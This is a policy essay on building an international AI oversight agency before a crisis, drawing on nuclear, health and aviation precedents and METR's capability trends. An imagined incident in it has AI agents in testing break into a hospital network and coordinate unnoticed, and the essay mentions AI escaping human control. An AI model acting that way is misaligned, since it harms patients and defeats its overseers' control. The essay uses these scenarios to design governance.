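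The WannaCry attack of 2017 is a good argument for setting up a body before a crisis. The ransomware, which locked people's files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that it led to very little international governance because no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared response. But governments sometimes bypass an existing body, as they did when they created the Nuclear Suppliers Group outside the IAEA. Founding an AI agency before a crisis would make it more likely, but not certain, that governments would give it new powers after one.

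### Would the powers arrive in time?

At the Barbados summit in November 2026, Guterres said governments must ensure that their "ability to govern the technology evolves just as quickly as the technology itself", according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). To do that, governments would have to move far faster than they did in past reforms.

The evaluator METR measures AI progress by "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate for METR that time horizons on mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. Dividing the length of a past reform by 3.6 gives the number of doublings that would fit into it:

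doublings = months ÷ 3.6

growth in time horizon = 2 to the power of the number of doublings

| Reform | Period | Months | Doublings at 3.6 months | Growth in time horizon | Doublings at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol | Ceasefire resolution on Iraq, April 1991, to Board approval, May 1997 | 73 | About 20 | Over a million times | About 10 |
| Health regulations | First SARS alert, March 2003, to adoption, May 2005 | 26 | About 7 | About 150 times | About 4 |
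| Aviation security audits | Attacks of September 2001 to first audit, November 2002 | 14 | About 4 | About 15 times | 2 |

The last column uses the slower rate that Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) found for the years since 2019.

The million-fold figure is not a forecast, and the trend could slow long before reaching it. In November 2026 the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours. Fifteen times that is about 400 hours, or ten working weeks, which is easy to imagine. A million times 27 hours is more than 13,000 years of one person's work, and METR has no way to test a model on a task that long.

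A time horizon also does not measure danger. METR (2026) warns that it does not show how long a model can work alone, and that the error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction. An error of that size changes the count by only one doubling, but an error in the trend would matter much more. In another post, METR (2026) says the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks.

Progress also varies by kind of work. When models designed new evaluations for METR, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's work with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times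 as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon was growing much more slowly than extrapolated.

Even at the slower rate, time horizons would grow fourfold in the 14 months that ICAO needed after 9/11, so inspectors would be applying rules to models considerably more capable than those the rules were written for. The table also understates the delay for the health regulations, which took effect 51 months after the first SARS alert.

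Governments have sometimes moved much faster. They adopted the nuclear accident treaties five months after Chernobyl, and the Security Council imposed its rules on terrorist financing in less than three weeks. Both times, much of the text already existed. The founders of an AI body can also have texts, staff and voting rules ready before a crisis.

### What researchers have proposed

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. A country would pass if it regulated civilian AI to a shared standard and enforced its rules. Certified countries could ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to sell those countries specialized chips. According to a summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, *Proposing an International Governance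 Regime for Civilian AI*, a few major players could begin, and the threat of losing trade would draw in others.

The 2023 plan is modeled partly on ICAO and the IMO, but neither organization punishes countries that fail audits. Instead, American and European regulators restrict airlines, and port officials detain ships. The plan would make trade penalties a condition of certification, so it would require much more at the start than ICAO or the IMO did.

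Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, prefers an agency that monitors companies and data centres directly. It would develop in five phases:

1. National AI institutes test the newest models.
2. The institutes build shared systems for exchanging data and testing together.
3. Governments agree on common standards at AI summits.
4. Monitors compare companies' conduct with the standards and try out remote checks.
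5. Auditors start trial inspections of data centres.

The network of institutes already does some of the work in the first two phases. Like the IAEA, the agency would also help countries benefit from the technology, which could attract the poorer states that asked in Barbados for access to computing power.

Belfield points out that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. That is a fair precedent for starting small, but the agency later grew less steadily than the five phases suggest. Its two largest gains in inspection powers came from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Additional Protocol, and both required new consent from states.

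To give states a reason to consent, Belfield would let only countries that comply with the agency's standards import the most advanced AI chips. This could be powerful leverage, since many steps in the AI supply chain rely on only one to three companies. But it depends on advanced AI continuing to need enormous data centres, and Belfield concedes that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would weaken the case. The plan could also take "years or decades", which is a serious problem if the METR trend continues.

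In *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026), Simon Chesterman and Wendy Hall, who both worked with the UN's former advisory body on AI, propose an agency closer to the small body in the four premises. It would collect evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, and help governments learn to regulate. It would not license every model. A coalition of willing states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and companies could start it. Chesterman and Hall name Britain, France, India, Japan and the Gulf states among the countries that could lead. They consider the United States and China indispensable later, but would not let them delay the founding.

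Wilkinson and colleagues think binding rules may become possible only after a crisis, so they concentrate on preparing for one. They identify four factors that affect whether a crisis produces effective governance:

- **Framing:** whether people see a shared danger or an isolated failure.
- **Authority:** whether someone whom others accept as legitimate can decide quickly.
- **Pathways:** whether laws, forums or emergency procedures already exist for acting on decisions.
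- **Incentives:** whether the important players have enough reason to keep the reform going.

The paper recommends drafting "off-the-shelf" treaties now. Governments would settle the main duties and wording in advance, but divide the text into modules so that they could adopt the parts that suited the crisis. They would also agree on "red lines", such as help with designing biological weapons, and crossing one would trigger fixed procedures. The paper's example is an American-led draft on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, which was ready years before governments agreed to the Kigali Amendment in 2016.

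A draft prepared in advance saves time but doesn't remove the objections to it. The WHO secretariat had a draft of new health regulations in 1998, but governments didn't resolve the matter until SARS. How much a reform would burden the governments that could block it seems to explain more of the historical cases than framing does. After Fukushima, hardly anyone doubted the danger, and the IAEA already had review teams, but governments still kept the reviews voluntary.

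### Provisions that make growth easier

A charter could settle some questions that governments would otherwise have to negotiate during a crisis. The time limits and majorities below are illustrations.

| Provision | How it could work for AI | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | States require developers to report serious incidents within a day, and near misses within a month | 24-hour notice under the health regulations |
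| Technical annexes | Changes to definitions and test methods take effect on a set date unless a third of members object | Tacit acceptance in shipping treaties |
| Voluntary reviews with a deadline | Experts review how willing states oversee AI, and after three years members vote on making the reviews compulsory | ICAO's first safety assessments |
| Dormant inspections | Members ratify inspection rules at the start, but inspectors can use them only after a two-thirds vote | The IAEA's special inspections, in part |
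| Scheduled reviews | Members re-examine the annexes every year and the charter every three years | The IAEA's two-year review of its first safeguards |
| Temporary emergency powers | Powers lapse after 90 days unless members renew them | The WHO's three-month recommendations |
| Secure funding | Compulsory dues pay for permanent staff and an emergency reserve | WHO dues and contingency fund |

Incident reporting is probably the best place to start. It has wide support, and it would give members a record of failures to cite when they later argued for stronger powers. But companies might keep quiet to protect their business, as governments have done with outbreaks. An AI agency could discourage this by temporarily withholding the names of companies that reported promptly and publishing the names of those that reported late.

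The annexes need a faster timetable than shipping rules have. An amendment to the main pollution treaty takes at least 16 months, long enough for more than four doublings at METR's rate. Allowing three months for objections and one month to prepare would be much better. But several countries rejected the WHO's 2024 amendments because their legal procedures took longer than the deadline. The fast procedure should therefore cover only details that national regulators can change on their own. Governments should use ordinary amendments for charges on companies or new rights of entry, as the dispute over the shipping carbon price suggests.

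Governments could be required to vote by a set date on whether to make reviews compulsory, but they could vote no. A stronger version would make the reviews compulsory on that date unless a majority voted to stop them. The WHO's evaluations of countries' readiness for epidemics have stayed voluntary since 2016, and nothing in their design required members to reconsider that.

Powers can weaken when they go unused, as the IAEA's special inspections did once people saw them as confrontational. Yearly practice inspections at companies that volunteered would help an AI agency keep its inspectors trained and make real inspections seem less hostile.

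The body would probably be chronically short of money. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than major AI companies spend in a week. An international agency could not match that spending, but it would need enough well-paid specialists to understand what companies show them. Members could cap any one country's share of the dues, so that a withdrawal like that of the United States from the WHO would do less damage.

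The drawback of all these provisions is that the easier they make growth, the less the agency looks like a small body. Governments' lawyers will read the dormant inspection rules before signing, and some will object to them as if they were already active. Similar worries led the WHO's members to rule out hidden powers in the Pandemic Agreement. Founders could put inspections in an optional protocol, but then a government with something to hide could stay out, as with the IAEA's Additional Protocol. Incident reporting, flexible annexes and a dated vote seem the most promising combination for a first charter, because none of them allows on-site inspections.

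### One imagined incident

Suppose 40 countries have nevertheless accepted all seven provisions. On 1 March, engineers at a company in country A discover that AI agents they were testing have broken into a hospital network in country B. A's law gives the company 24 hours to tell the national AI institute, which has another 24 hours to tell the agency. By 3 March the agency has informed B and sent every member a technical description of the break-in, without naming the company. Two more hospitals find traces that match the description and disconnect their systems.

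The agency asks for the full logs, but the company sends only a summary. On 10 March the agency's director asks the members to activate the inspection rules for this incident. Thirty-six of the 40 members vote, so the proposal needs 24 votes, and it gets 27. Four days later inspectors arrive at the company. They read the logs on the company's computers and may not copy the model, an arrangement similar to the managed access that states can require under the Additional Protocol. They discover that the agents had been exchanging instructions for three weeks without the company noticing.

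On 20 April members adopt a change to an annex that requires an outside organization to confirm, before any similar test, that the test systems have no connection to the internet. The change fails if 14 of the 40 members object within three months. Only five do, and it takes effect on 20 August, less than six months after the discovery. At METR's rate, that is about one and a half doublings. The inspection power has already lapsed, on 8 June, so members that want permanent inspections have to propose an amendment, but they can point to what the inspectors found.

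The response could fail at several points. For example, A might refuse to admit the inspectors. The agency would have no force to use against it, but could report the refusal, and other members could restrict the company's sales.

The outcome would be worse if the company were in country C, which had not joined, because the agency would have the hospitals' records but no right to see the company's. Members could require every company that sells AI in their markets to accept the reporting and inspection rules, much as ports apply pollution rules to ships from countries that objected to those rules. This would work only if the members' markets were valuable enough for the company to comply rather than leave.

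### Objections to starting small

Regulators can improve aviation rules after a plane crash, but the first AI disaster may be irreversible if a system escapes human control or helps someone start a pandemic. Chesterman and Hall argue that if governments wait for a crisis before building serious institutions, "we will already have failed".

Founding a small body now is better than waiting, but it doesn't fully answer this objection if the important powers still come only after a disaster. Activating those powers on evidence of danger, rather than harm, would partly address this. For example, inspections could begin when a model exceeded an agreed threshold in tests of its ability to design biological weapons. But governments would have to accept such a trigger before seeing any damage, which they have rarely done.

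A weak body might also give governments an excuse to do nothing more. Governments first treated the IAEA's guidelines on nuclear accidents as a substitute for a treaty, but after Chernobyl they used them to draft two. Voluntary promises by companies carry a similar risk. In September 2026 President Trump brought together several top executives, who signed an agreement that The Brussels Times describes as mainly about self-regulation. A charter that required a vote on a set date would at least make governments say publicly whether they thought voluntary measures were working.

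The refusal of leading states is harder to overcome, and American opposition was enough to end the biological weapons protocol in 2001. A coalition could start an AI agency without the United States or China, but it could not reach most of the companies it needed to inspect. Belfield's chip restrictions would need American support because they build on US-led export controls. If the coalition instead used access to its own markets as leverage, it might face retaliation like the sanctions Washington threatened over the shipping carbon price.

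Excluding countries could also cause resentment. Hatz notes that plans based on a club of advanced states risk deepening global inequality, and critics say the same of the nuclear regime. A coalition should therefore let any country join on the same terms and share useful research and training from the start. That wouldn't persuade the United States, but it would make the agency harder to dismiss as a cartel.

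Companies hold most of the evidence, and even cooperative ones may not let others publish it. METR could report its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its own findings depended on it.

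An international agency should have at least the same right. Its inspectors could also see confidential material without publishing it, as IAEA inspectors do. National governments would have to impose the legal duties on companies, since a treaty among states does not normally bind a company directly. Even then, inspectors might miss evidence that the company had not noticed or understood.

Emergency powers may outlast the emergency, as the Security Council's 2001 rules on terrorism did. If each power expired automatically, those who wanted to keep it would have to argue for renewal, though members might renew it out of habit. The charter could require a larger majority for each renewal and let affected companies and countries appeal to an independent panel, an option Toronto did not have during SARS.
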